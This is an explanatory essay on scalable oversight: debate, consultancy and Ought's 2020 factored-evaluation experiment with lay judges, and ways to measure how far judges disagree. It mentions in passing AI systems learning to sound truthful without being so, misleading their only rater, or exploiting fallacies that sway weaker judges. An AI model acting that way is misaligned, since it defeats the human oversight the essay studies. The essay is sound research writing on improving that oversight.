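# Disagreement among human judges as a limit on scalable oversight experiments

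## Human judges in tests of AI oversight

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on tasks that those people could not check unaided. Such methods are needed because a common way to train AI systems, reinforcement learning from human feedback, relies on human ratings. People score or rank a model's outputs, and the developer trains the model to produce outputs that people rate highly. This works only as far as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) argues that where raters cannot, the method trains a model to sound truthful, which a model can do without being truthful.

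Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, borrow an example from the researcher Ajeya Cotra in which a language model has absorbed more medical research than any one clinician, but also much outdated or debunked research and many uninformed social media posts. A group of people without medical training must try to get only sound advice from the model without consulting a clinician or a medical textbook. They would have to decide which of its answers to trust, with no straightforward way of knowing whether they had decided well.

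Human judgment still matters in oversight tests, even though models have become strong raters. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items with reference answers, on subjects such as unsafe plans by AI agents and deceptive behaviour by models. Committees of three people were right on 62.5% of the items, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%. On 12.7% of all items, the committee was right and Sonnet was wrong. The researchers chose tasks on which both people and models make mistakes, so the 62.5% does not measure how well people judge in general. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues find human judgments at every stage of training a model to behave as people want, from choosing the data to auditing the finished system, and complain that researchers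 have hardly examined the nature of those judgments.

### Cutting a hard question into small ones

In its *Cognitive Science* research agenda, the UK's AI Security Institute describes the common idea behind these methods as reducing hard problems to easier ones on which human judgment is reliable. Christiano and colleagues (2018) proposed an early version, iterated amplification, in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. A person facing a hard question thinks of useful subquestions, gives each to a copy of an AI system, and uses the answers to answer the original question. The system then learns to imitate the answers that the person and the copies produce together, which makes it a better assistant for the next round.

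*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) uses an arithmetic example to show how far a debate can reduce what the judge has to check. Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are up to about a billion, which is too many to recount. She must also state how many lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes her figure for the upper half. If her total is false, her figure for at least one half must be false too, and her opponent Bob says which. They repeat this with the half Bob picks, and because a billion is roughly 2 to the power of 30, about thirty rounds bring them down to a single number. Up to this point, the judge has only had to add and subtract. The judge then tests whether that number is prime, and the result settles who was right about the original total.

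The verdict depends entirely on the last check. This is harmless with primes, since any two competent judges will get the same answer. Most questions that people want to ask an AI system do not end in such a clear-cut check. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, call a task crisp if success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the answer, and fuzzy if the criteria are unclear and reasonable experts may disagree. Checking whether a piece of code runs is a crisp task, but working out what a research paper implies is a fuzzy one, and dividing it into parts may well leave a person with smaller fuzzy tasks.

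### Debate, consultancy and factored evaluation

In debate, two AI systems read a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to some limit. A person reads the exchange and picks as the winner the side that gave the most true and useful information. Irving and colleagues give the example of asking where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that Bali is out because the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply, she gives up and Bob wins.

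The judge never hears most of what could be said about Alaska and Bali. The exchange follows a single line of argument, and the hope is that two strong players, each looking for the other's weakest point, will follow the line that decides the question. It should also stop at a statement that the judge can assess correctly and that the losing side sees no way to overturn. The judge's certainty is not a reliable sign that the exchange has reached that point. After the second move, for example, the traveller may think Bali is obviously right because they have forgotten about the passport.

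Debate rests on the claim, which Irving and colleagues call empirical, that it is harder to lie in a debate than to refute a lie. If that holds, two systems that practise against each other will learn that honesty wins. Their only reward is a human verdict at the end of each debate. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues also suggest training another model to predict the verdicts, so that people need to judge only some of the debates. That model can learn about judging only from those people's verdicts.

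Consultancy is the comparison condition that shows what the opponent in a debate contributes. One adviser argues for one answer, and the judge may ask questions before deciding. In Michael and colleagues' version, the adviser has to argue for the wrong answer half of the time. In the holiday example, suppose the adviser is assigned Bali and the traveller has no passport and no time to get one. With no opposing adviser, nobody will mention the passport unless the traveller asks. The setup imitates the worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a knowledgeable system may be misleading the only person who rates it.

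The judges in that experiment answered questions about short stories they had not read. Human debaters, most of them from a university debating team, had the full text and could reveal short verified quotations. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. When GPT-4 argued instead, the researchers found no difference between debate and consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites this experiment and two later studies as finding that judges were less accurate with consultancy than with debate, so the direction of the result has held up reasonably well.

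A debate judge normally reads the whole exchange. The research group Ought wanted a method for arguments too long for any one judge to read, so it divided the judging among several people, an approach Ought (2020) calls factored evaluation. An expert reads a film review and writes a claim about it, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert supports this root claim with subclaims, and supports each subclaim with quotations from the review. A second expert adds quotations that count against each step. Each judge sees only one step of the resulting claim tree. One judge assumes the subclaims are true and estimates how likely the root claim is, while another reads a subclaim with its quotations and estimates how likely the subclaim is. These estimates, from 0% to 100%, are the judges' credences.

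Human judges therefore give verdicts at every step of the tree. Ought uses the credences on each step to accept or reject it, and accepts the root claim only if every step passes. This weakest-link rule makes each judgment matter more than it would in a vote, where the other judges can outvote an outlier.

### Why the judges are lay people and the answers known

These methods are hard to test on the systems they are meant for. Debate is for questions that have no other source of truth, because if there were one, developers could train on it directly. Without one, nobody can check whether the judge got the answer right. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, both then at OpenAI, proposed that experimenters begin with questions to which they know the answer and the judge does not, and count a debate as a success if the correct answer wins.

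The experiments also need a stronger AI, or a substitute for one. In 2018 hardly any system could argue in plain language, so Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters information that the judge lacks. In their words, this replaces "thinks better" with "knows more". A lay judge who has not read the story, facing debaters who have, represents people facing a system that understands something they do not. Bowman and colleagues describe a related design, which Cotra had named sandwiching, where the model's ability on the task lies between that of ordinary participants and that of experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and experts assess the answers only at the end. A test set with trusted answers can replace the experts where one exists.

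Irving and Askell add three conditions for such a question. The false answer has to be plausible, or the honest debater wins for uninteresting reasons. A full proof must be too long to fit in the debate, or there is nothing to argue about. The judge must also be able to check something. If two debaters have seen a coin land and the judge has not, the judge cannot tell from their arguments who is right.

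The short stories in Michael and colleagues' experiment suit these conditions well. They are fiction, so general knowledge doesn't help. In 91% of the debates, judges started with a credence between 45% and 55%. The questions also had definite answers that a patient reader could find. They came from a set that most readers get wrong when they have 45 seconds with the story, but that every reader in the original checks got right with unlimited time.

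Hiding a text from judges reproduces one part of the oversight problem, a gap in what the two sides have read. It may not reproduce the case where a system reasons better than its judge from the same facts. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tried to get closer to that case in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* by hiding no text. They had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of little-known scientific and technological subjects before people with no expertise in them. Debate raised the share of correct judgments from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy brought no gain. Using questions with known answers also simplifies the problem. Irving and Askell suggest choosing questions on which the experts in a field agree, and they call the result only approximate truth. On fuzzy questions, where experts may differ, the answer key is itself someone's judgment.

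### What Irving and Askell expected of judges

Irving and Askell wrote their paper as an appeal to psychologists and other social scientists because they thought the human judge was the largest unknown. They expected people to differ considerably in how well they answer questions, and probably in how well they judge debates. Their stated intuition was that debate amplifies a judge's strengths and weaknesses. It would lead a judge above some threshold of ability towards the truth, but debaters who had learned which fallacies work would lead a judge below it further into error. They did not know which side of the threshold people fall on, and they allowed that it might vary between questions.

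In an informal trial at OpenAI, two debaters argued before a layperson about whether two classes of computational problem are probably equal. The layperson misunderstood the question and picked the liar, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. In a second debate, the judge could interrupt with questions, and every judge, including several who saw only the transcript, identified the honest side. Two debates prove very little, but the first gives some reason to worry that a judge may misunderstand the question before weighing any arguments.

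They hoped that some judges would prove exceptionally good, as some amateurs had in forecasting tournaments, and that training could improve the others. One way they suggested to find the good judges without an answer key was to compare each judge's verdicts with those of other judges. This is sensible if judges mostly make different mistakes, but if many make the same one, the comparison will screen out the judges who are right.

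They also expected some disagreement to remain however good the judges became, but they were writing mainly about values. They thought people would differ about which actions are good even after unlimited knowledge and reflection, and that a well-designed AI system could respond by choosing an action acceptable on either view or by waiting while people deliberate further. They made no comparable forecast about small factual claims, such as whether a quotation supports a sentence about a film. Judges would probably disagree much less about such claims, and waiting for people's values to converge would not resolve the disagreements that remained.

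They thought experiments with people were needed to find out how much judges would disagree, and in what ways. Disagreement was also bound to matter in practice. They thought training might need thousands or tens of thousands of participants to give millions of short answers, so a developer could not just pick one trusted judge and accept that person's quirks.

Most debate experiments since then have not settled the question because, as Carro and colleagues note, they used a single judge for each debate. An average accuracy of 58% could mean that 58% of the debates would convince every judge of the truth and the rest would fool every judge. It could also mean that each debate would split its judges 58 to 42. Replacing the judge would never change the verdict in the first case, but often would in the second. Ought gave each step to several people, who disagreed so much that Ought called its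 method brittle. AISI says it knows of no earlier work that tests, with human participants, how small changes affect oversight protocols.

Judges may disagree because they make random errors, in which case averaging several judgments helps. They may also disagree because the claim is so unclear that careful readers can reasonably reach different answers, in which case there is no single right verdict for an average to approach. Judges may also agree closely because they all make the same mistake, which measuring their disagreement will not reveal. All three problems can affect a protocol that ends with a human judging a small claim, and if judges disagree about that claim, it is unclear how much the protocol's verdict can be trusted.

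## Ought's 2020 experiment with lay judges

In 2019 Ought was a small non-profit research group that wanted to know whether many people could solve a hard problem together if each of them saw only a small part of it, an approach it called factored cognition. It ran its experiments with people because no machine learning system of the time could reason well enough about open-ended questions to take part. The experiment it reported in January 2020 was a much simpler successor to one that had become unmanageable.

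### The album-review experiments of 2019

Until March 2019, participants in Ought's experiments broke a task into easier tasks, gave these to other participants and assembled the results. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives three reasons why the group then switched to breaking down the checking of answers. First, any interesting task had needed an extremely large tree of subtasks. Second, checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku. Third, a demonstration shows an AI model in training what a good answer looks like, but a model that cannot copy the demonstration exactly also has to learn which of its imperfect attempts is better. People supply that information when they compare two answers.

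The new experiments used album reviews from the music site Pitchfork. A judge had to work out what the reviewer thought of the album but could read at most 650 characters, too few for the whole review. Two experts who could read all of it each offered an answer. One was honest, and the other tried to get the judge to accept a plausible wrong answer. Neither could misquote the review. The judge could ask them up to six questions, each of which started a new round. In that round both experts answered the question, again one honestly and one not, and a different judge, who could also ask up to six questions, had to choose between their answers. The process could end only when a judge picked an answer without asking anything.

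In an extreme case, one question about a review led to 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 participants. After more than two months, nobody had reached a verdict on the original question. In response, Ought tried having the two experts agree on one branch to explore and concede the rest to each other. This made the exercise more like a debate, which also follows a single line of argument.

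The staff had hoped that participants would discover good ways of questioning the experts by trying to win. Participants mostly found tactics that suited the game's rules and the album reviews but would probably have been useless elsewhere. One of the more general ideas came from William Saunders, who had joined as a research intern that May. He suggested that the experts write out the whole argument for each answer in a standard format before anyone judged it. The claim trees in the 2020 experiment follow the same idea.

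By October 2019, Ought had not shown that its judges reliably picked the honest answer. It had also noticed that even skilled participants misread questions or passages and chose the wrong answer by accident. To correct for this, Ought planned to give the same subtask to several people and have them vote. Voting works well if the errors are accidental, because other people are unlikely to make the same mistake in the same place. It also decided to test its method in smaller parts, starting with single-layer trees.

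### How the experts built a claim tree

For the next experiment, the team switched to randomly chosen reviews by the film critic Roger Ebert and dropped the questioning. The expert who wrote a root claim had to be at least 90% sure that it was true or that it was false, and Ought treated this opinion as the ground truth. The same expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false.

The second expert's quotations could undermine the root claim or a subclaim, or show that the first expert had taken a quotation out of context. The second expert also rebutted true claims this way, so judges who saw evidence always saw some that supported the wrong conclusion.

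The team made three versions of each tree. At depth 0, the baseline, judges saw only the root claim. If they could already tell true claims from false ones, by knowing the film or guessing from the wording, the other versions would have less room to improve their accuracy. At depth 1, judges saw the claim with up to 200 characters of supporting quotations and 200 characters of rebuttal.

At depth 2, subclaims came between the root claim and the quotations, and different people judged different steps. Judges of the root claim had to take the subclaims on trust, and judges of a subclaim did not see the root claim it was meant to support. At least four people judged each step, and each judge wrote a short explanation of their credence.

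### From credences to a verdict

Ought combined several credences on a step by taking a percentile of them and comparing it with a threshold. For example, if four judges give credences of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, there are three gaps between the values. A quarter of three is 0.75, so the 25th percentile lies three quarters of the way from 10% to 20%, at 17.5%. If the threshold is 50%, the step fails.

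The choice of percentile determines how much weight sceptical judges get. For the same four credences, the 50th percentile is 25% and the 1st percentile is 10.3%, which is close to the credence of the most sceptical judge. A rule that uses the 1st percentile therefore lets one sceptical judge reject a step, however sure the others are.

The weakest-link rule then combines the steps. If Q(s) stands for the chosen percentile of the credences on step s, and t for the threshold, the tree passes when

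min Q(s) > t,

where the minimum runs over all the steps in the tree. A tree with four subclaims has five steps: one from the subclaims to the root claim, and one from the quotations to each subclaim. If four of them reach 95% and the fifth falls below the threshold, the rule rejects the root claim.

The team prioritized precision over recall, so it would rather reject many true claims than accept a few false ones. This makes sense when overseeing an AI system that may be trying to mislead people, although a method that rejects most true claims is not very useful.

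### Results at the three depths

The team built 51 trees and restricted its analysis to the 49 that had at least four judgments on every step. Of these, 24 had true root claims and 25 had false ones. The 49 trees had 207 steps at depth 2, or about four per tree. The dataset contains 2,722 judgments: 826 at depth 0, 344 at depth 1 and 1,552 at depth 2.

At depth 0, the baseline, the median credence was 50% for both true and false claims. When participants had to choose between "true" and "false", they judged 20 of the 51 claims correctly, about as many as they would have by tossing a coin. So whatever the judges got right at the other depths probably came from the evidence.

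For each depth, Ought then searched for the percentile and threshold that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision above 80%.

| Depth | Percentile | Threshold | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72nd | 59% | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 30th | 69% | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
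| 2 | 1st | 23% | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

The depth 0 result is a reason for caution about the other two. Judges there had no evidence, yet they reached perfect precision because the search found a rule that accepted only two claims, both true. Trying enough rules on about fifty claims will produce some that look good. The results at depths 1 and 2 are clearly better, since those rules accepted nine or ten true claims and only one or two false ones, but they are still the best the team could find after looking at the data.

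The comparison between depths 1 and 2 matters because factored evaluation is meant to handle arguments too long for one judge. Adding a layer should therefore allow judges to reach better verdicts than they could from a few quotations. Depth 2 did slightly better in this experiment, but the team said that its results do not show whether the two depths really differ.

Some evidence that the judges could tell true claims from false ones does not depend on the best-fitting rule. Ought also took the 25th percentile of the credences on every depth-2 step and looked at the weakest step in each tree. Only one tree with a true root claim had a step below 25%, compared with nine trees with false root claims. Rejecting those ten trees would have caught nine of the 25 false claims and lost one true one. But the other 16 false claims would have made up about four in ten of the accepted claims, so the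 absence of a very weak step was a poor reason to accept a claim.

### How far the judges disagreed

When the team plotted every credence on the 207 steps, judges differed widely on most steps. Given the same few lines of text, some judges thought a claim likely and others thought it unlikely. The team had expected occasional errors that combining several judgments would smooth out.

Ought showed this spread in a chart but did not report a statistic for it, such as a standard deviation or a measure of chance-corrected agreement. This makes it hard to compare its judges with those in other studies. Ought published the full dataset, including the judges' written explanations, so other researchers could calculate these statistics.

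The judges gave higher credences to true claims than to false ones. Some true claims seemed obviously true to everyone, with high average credences and little spread, but no false claim seemed obviously false in the same way. The average credence was above 50% on most steps, even for claims that the experts had written as false. The experts thought their false claims were much more obviously false than the judges did.

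Averaging over more judges reduces scatter, but it doesn't correct a general lean towards "true". If ten judges are too trusting by about the same amount, their average is too trusting as well, and adding ninety similar judges only makes that wrong average more precise. Ought noted that it would have accepted more false claims if it had simply averaged the credences on each step. The lean may also help explain why the best-fitting rule at depth 2 used the 1st percentile, which puts nearly all the weight on the least trusting judge.

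Some of this apparent trust may have been correct, however, because judges and experts were answering different questions. The expert, who had read the whole review, estimated how likely a claim was to be true, while a judge at depth 2 estimated how likely it was given certain subclaims or quotations. Suppose a false root claim follows from four subclaims, one of which is false. Judges of the root claim should give it a high credence, because they have to assume that all four subclaims are true and leave it to the judges of the false one to reject the argument. Similarly, a misleading quotation can justify a high credence in a false subclaim if the judge has no other evidence. A judge could therefore follow the instructions exactly and still give a credence far from the expert's.

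This explains some of the gap between judges and experts, but not why judges who saw the same step disagreed with one another. Some may have been careless, some may have understood "likely" differently, and some claims may have been so vague that careful readers would dispute them. Ought did not report giving the same judges the same step twice, some weeks apart, which would have been one way to begin separating these causes. If judges' second credences differed from their first as much as they differed from other judges' credences, most of the disagreement would be random.

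### Why Ought called the method brittle

The spread mattered more because reasonable ways of combining the credences could give different verdicts. The team showed this by applying three settings to the same judgments on the depth-2 trees.

| Setting | Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
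| 3 | 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

In whole claims, setting 1 accepts nine true claims and one false one, setting 2 accepts 12 true and eight false, and setting 3 accepts six true and four false. A claim accepted under setting 1 is therefore very probably true, while 40% of those accepted under either of the other settings are false. Setting 3's overall accuracy of 55% is little better than the 51% that would come from rejecting every claim, since 25 of the 49 claims were false.

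Someone who had never seen the data might well choose setting 3, which uses the median judge and requires 75% confidence. Setting 1 looks much stranger, because it accepts a step even when the most sceptical judge is only 30% confident in it.

In a made-up example, four judges give one step credences of 30%, 55%, 70% and 90%, and another step 20%, 65%, 90% and 95%. Setting 1 accepts the first step and rejects the second, while Settings 2 and 3 reject the first and accept the second. If all the judges had given credences between 85% and 95%, every setting would have accepted both steps, so the choice of setting matters here only because the judges disagree.

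This is what Ought meant when it called the method brittle, "even for arguments which only have a few steps". The three settings are too far apart to prove that a small adjustment would upset the results. At the 1st percentile, raising the threshold from 23% to 29% loses only one true claim. The team's survey of all possible settings is better evidence, because only a small part of the range gave high precision and accuracy. A person choosing a setting without an answer key would have no way to find that part.

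Ought's published figures contain a few inconsistencies. The text reports nine false positives at the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, and lists nine trees by number. With 12 correctly accepted claims, nine false positives would give a precision and an accuracy of 0.57 each, but the table gives 0.60 and 0.59, which imply eight. The counts of accepted and rejected claims for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51 trees, although Ought said it had limited the analysis to 49. Ought also gives the average number of judgments per claim at depth 0 as 18.86, but 826 judgments on 49 claims come to 16.86. None of this changes the overall finding, but moving a single claim from one column to another shifts the precision by three percentage points because each figure is based on so little data.

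### The flaws that Ought listed

Ought described its analysis as exploratory and asked readers to interpret the results cautiously, partly because it had chosen the percentiles and thresholds after seeing the data. It had set a threshold beforehand based on earlier work, but the new setup was too different for that threshold to be useful. A fairer test would have been to choose the setting on one group of trees and measure its accuracy on another. Choosing settings after seeing the data weakens the best figures, such as the precision of 0.91, much more than the finding of brittleness, which rests on how much the results vary between settings.

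Ought's own employees wrote the claims, knowing what the experiment was for. The person who wrote a claim also built its tree, and writers were told to choose claims that a depth-2 tree could support well. Most claims also required only a small leap from the text. Ought therefore did not think that its results applied to a broad set of claims. Disagreement would probably be no lower on claims that require longer chains of inference, since people disagreed this much about claims that experts had picked to suit the method.

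The experts' skill may also have distorted the results. An untrained expert may argue less well for a false claim than for a true one, because it is harder to find quotations that support something the reviewer did not mean. Judges would then spot false claims more easily than if a skilled liar had argued for them. The team recommended that future experimenters check for this, since a capable AI system might not have the same weakness.

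Many participants also judged several steps of the same tree, because the pool of participants was small. Each judge was meant to see only one step, and someone who has already read one subclaim and its quotations brings that knowledge to the next. The team tried to avoid such assignments and never showed the same person both the depth-1 and the depth-2 version of a tree. They also asked participants whether earlier steps had influenced them and excluded the judgments of those who said yes, but this relied on participants noticing the influence.

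The data collection also had flaws. The instructions to judges changed slightly as participants gave feedback, although the team did not think this affected the results much. Some steps received exactly four judgments and others received more. This is a particular problem for a rule based on the 1st percentile, because the lowest of ten credences will usually be lower than the lowest of four, so steps with more judges are harder to pass. Judges of root claims could read up to 600 characters at depth 2 but only 400 at depth 1, and even with that advantage depth 2 was not clearly better.

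The most important flaw for studying disagreement is that the task itself may have been unclear. Ought thought the high variance was a sign of this. If participants did not know how strictly to read a claim, or how much support a quotation had to give, the spread of their credences partly reflects unclear instructions. The team suggested starting with something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic. This would be a good test of whether participants understand the procedure, but it would tell researchers little about harder cases, because people already agree about arithmetic and Ought had set out to address questions without such clear-cut answers.

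### Three proposed remedies

Ought proposed three changes that it thought should improve the results: more varied types of argument and evidence, larger trees, and different guidelines for participants.

The second expert could reply to an argument only with quotations from the review, but sometimes the flaw in an argument is missing evidence, which no quotation can show. The team suggested also allowing rebuttals in the form of claims, each with its own supporting quotations and its own rebuttal. Larger trees would let experts divide a complicated step into simpler ones, and would leave more room for evidence that is spread across a whole review rather than stated in any one sentence. New guidelines, more practice and more feedback would help judges understand what they were supposed to assess.

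The team had not tried any of these changes and said it could not be confident they would work. The experiment gives less support to larger trees than to the other two changes, since going from one layer to two had brought no clear improvement. Larger trees were also the most important of the three to Ought's ambitions. The team hoped that trees of depth 5 would one day let people evaluate claims about entire collections of books, and that untrained judges could spot-check the arguments of experts in fields the judges knew nothing about.

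### What became of the work

Owain Evans, one of the project's five researchers, announced the results on LessWrong, an online forum used by many AI safety researchers. *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020) presents them as evidence about whether debate, iterated amplification and related approaches can work. In the only comment on the post, Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor, later asked whether this was the group's final update. He found the experiments inconclusive, could not find anything more recent, and wanted to know what had happened and what it implied about such approaches.

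Ought had stopped its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019, before it published the results, and it does not appear to have published the follow-up experiments it had proposed. It went on to build Elicit, a software tool that at first helped people make forecasts. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (October 2020) still listed factored cognition, factored evaluation and debate among the approaches that would probably be necessary for AI to surpass human performance on hard qualitative questions. It described all three as "yet unproven" and called forecasting a proving ground for delegating thought to machines.

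Elicit later became a research assistant that finds and summarises scientific papers. Its developers still described it as an application of factored cognition, but language models now made the small judgments that people had made before. To find out whether a study was double-blind, for example, the system could break the question down until a model only had to check whether a paragraph mentioned a placebo. Users could inspect the steps, but a panel of lay judges no longer gave credences on each one.

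In September 2023, Ought (2023) announced that it had sold the intellectual property behind Elicit to a new company, also called Elicit, and that most of its staff had moved there. The board, which included Evans and Paul Christiano, expected Ought's operations to be minimal for the next few years but said they might resume if the new company returned profits to its investors. Elicit kept the aim of using machine learning to scale up good reasoning, with researchers as its first users.

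Two researchers from the 2020 experiment, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, now lead the company. In a June 2026 interview, Cognitive Revolution's *Radically Better Reasoning*, they still argued for process supervision, which means supervising the steps of a system's reasoning rather than its answers. Ought did not mention disagreement among judges as a reason when it explained the move to forecasting and the creation of the company. It also seems never to have reported whether any of its three remedies would have reduced that disagreement.

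## How much lay people disagree about what is true, and why

Comparing Ought's judges with those in other studies would take a figure for how far they agreed, and researchers have several to choose from.

### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two judges give the same label. It can be high by chance when both judges use the same label most of the time. If two people label steps without reading them, and each calls a random 95% valid, they will agree on about 90% of the steps.

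Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the raw agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected if each judge assigned labels at random while using each label as often as before. Kappa is 1 when the judges always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often. The table shows the calculation for two judges, A and B, on two made-up sets of 20 steps.

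| | Balanced set | Lopsided set |
|---|---|---|
| Both say valid | 9 | 18 |
| Both say invalid | 9 | 0 |
| Only A says valid | 1 | 1 |
| Only B says valid | 1 | 1 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 90.5% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |

In the balanced set, each judge accepts half of the steps, so they would agree on 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% of them by chance. In the lopsided set, each accepts 19 of the 20 steps, so they would agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% by chance. Raw agreement of 90% is therefore far better than chance in the balanced set and slightly worse than chance in the lopsided one.

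The low kappa reflects a real disagreement. In the lopsided set, each judge rejected one step, and they picked different ones, so their high raw agreement should not reassure anyone relying on them to find bad steps. However, a kappa based on so few rejections is unstable. If B had also rejected the step that A rejected, kappa would have been 0.64. A study with lopsided labels should therefore report raw agreement and the label counts as well. Lopsided labels can easily arise in experiments like Ought's, where the judges' average credence was above 50% on most steps.

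Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to more than two judges by counting the pairs of judges who agree. If three of four judges accept a step and one rejects it, three of the six pairs agree, so the agreement on that step is 50%. Pₒ is the average of this agreement over all steps, and Pₑ is calculated from how often the whole group used each label.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

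α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between judgments of the same item, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between any two judgments in the whole dataset. Alpha works even when items have different numbers of judges. It can also count 40% versus 50% as a small disagreement and 10% versus 90% as a large one, which makes it suitable for credences.

For example, two judges might give one step credences of 20% and 30%, another 50% and 60%, and another 80% and 90%. If disagreement is measured by squared differences, Dₒ is 100 and Dₑ is 1,500, so alpha is 0.93. If a researcher first turns the credences into verdicts with a threshold of 55%, the judges split on the middle step and alpha falls to 0.44. Agreement on the same judgments can therefore be excellent or mediocre, depending on whether the researcher compares credences or verdicts.

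### Agreement is not accuracy

None of these measures takes the correct answer into account. But on yes-or-no questions that have a correct answer, disagreement limits how accurate judges can be on average. If two judges give different labels on 30% of the items, one of them is wrong on each of those items, so their average accuracy cannot be above 85%. Agreement does not guarantee any minimum accuracy, since two judges can agree on every item and be wrong on all of them.

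How often judges agree on a wrong answer depends on how their errors are related. If two judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they agree on 68% of the items, with both right on 64% and both wrong on 4%. If they agree on 80% instead, they are making many of the same mistakes.

In Ought's experiment, judges sometimes agreed with each other when the verdict was wrong. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, its rule accepted a tree only if roughly three quarters of the credences on every step were above 50%. The rule accepted nine false claims, and in each case most judges thought every step was likely.

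Conversely, a panel's majority vote can be accurate even when its judges often disagree. Suppose nine judges assess a set of claims, half of them true, and on each claim five judges are right and four are wrong. The majority vote is right every time, but only 16 of the 36 pairs of judges (44%) agree on each claim, and Fleiss's kappa is −0.11. A researcher who looked only at agreement would reject this panel.

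Asking judges how sure they are may not reveal errors they share. *Inter-Item Differences in Metacognitive Judgments* discusses a finding from several domains that, when choosing between two options, people are more confident in an option when more people choose it, whether or not it is correct. On a question that misleads most people, the majority would then be confident in the wrong answer.

People can also agree because they respond to the same superficial feature. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, built simple predictors that used only the surface form of two chatbot answers. These matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a widely used set of comparisons between chatbot answers. A judge could therefore agree with the voters fairly often without understanding either answer. This does not prove that the voters ignored the content, since a better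 answer may also look different from a worse one.

### Six sources of disagreement

*A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues, 2024) uses a framework from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors, who studied decisions such as criminal sentences. The framework arranges judgments in a grid, with a row for each judge and a column for each case, and distinguishes three kinds of noise. Level noise is the standard deviation of the judges' averages, so a magistrate who grants bail more often than colleagues adds to it. Pattern noise arises when judges differ over particular cases, for example when a generally harsh judge is lenient towards white-collar criminals. Occasion noise is variation in the same judge from day to day, for example with the weather.

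Level noise can be zero even when judges disagree about every case. If one magistrate grants bail only to the first five of ten defendants and another only to the last five, both grant it half the time.

Pattern noise is harder to measure. One formula averages the labels for each sentence and takes the standard deviation of those averages, but this gives 0.49 even when all annotators agree that 60 sentences are plausible and 40 are not. Kejriwal and colleagues therefore calculated the spread of labels for each sentence, and then the standard deviation of those spreads. Their measure is zero under perfect agreement, but it is also zero if annotators disagree by the same amount on every sentence, because it measures how much the spread varies between sentences and not how large it is.

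For judges who assess steps in an argument, it helps to divide the causes more finely.

Judges may misread a quotation through inattention, or give a different credence on another day for no good reason. Giving a judge the same step twice can reveal this. Suppose the average squared difference is 200 between one judge's two credences and 800 between the credences of two different judges. Random inconsistency then accounts for a quarter of the disagreement, and stable differences between people account for the rest. The two attempts must be far enough apart that the judge forgets the first answer, or judges will look more consistent than they are.

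Judges may also use the credence scale differently. Suppose A gives four steps 60%, 80%, 90% and 70%, and B gives them 40%, 60%, 70% and 50%. They rank the steps identically, and subtracting each judge's own average removes the whole disagreement. But if steps are accepted only when their credence is above 65%, A accepts three and B accepts one. A constant gap can also mean that B really is more sceptical. Asking both judges what odds they would accept in a bet on each step would help to separate the two explanations. If they would accept the same bets, they differ only in how they use the numbers.

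Judges may disagree about a claim because it is ambiguous. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gave its annotators the example "India is larger than China", which could refer to population or land area. Researchers can test for this by writing each reading as a separate claim and asking judges about all of them. If the judges agree about each reading but not about the original sentence, the wording caused the disagreement.

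Judges may disagree because they lack context that would settle the question and guess differently about what the rest of the text says. If their credences converge when they see more of the text, missing context was the cause. Missing context does not always produce disagreement, because most judges may make the same wrong guess when the excerpt makes it seem obvious.

Some judges may know things that others don't. A judge who has seen the film, or who knows how the critic usually writes, can understand a quotation better than the others. A researcher can test for this by asking the judges what they know, or by giving them all the relevant fact and seeing whether they still disagree.

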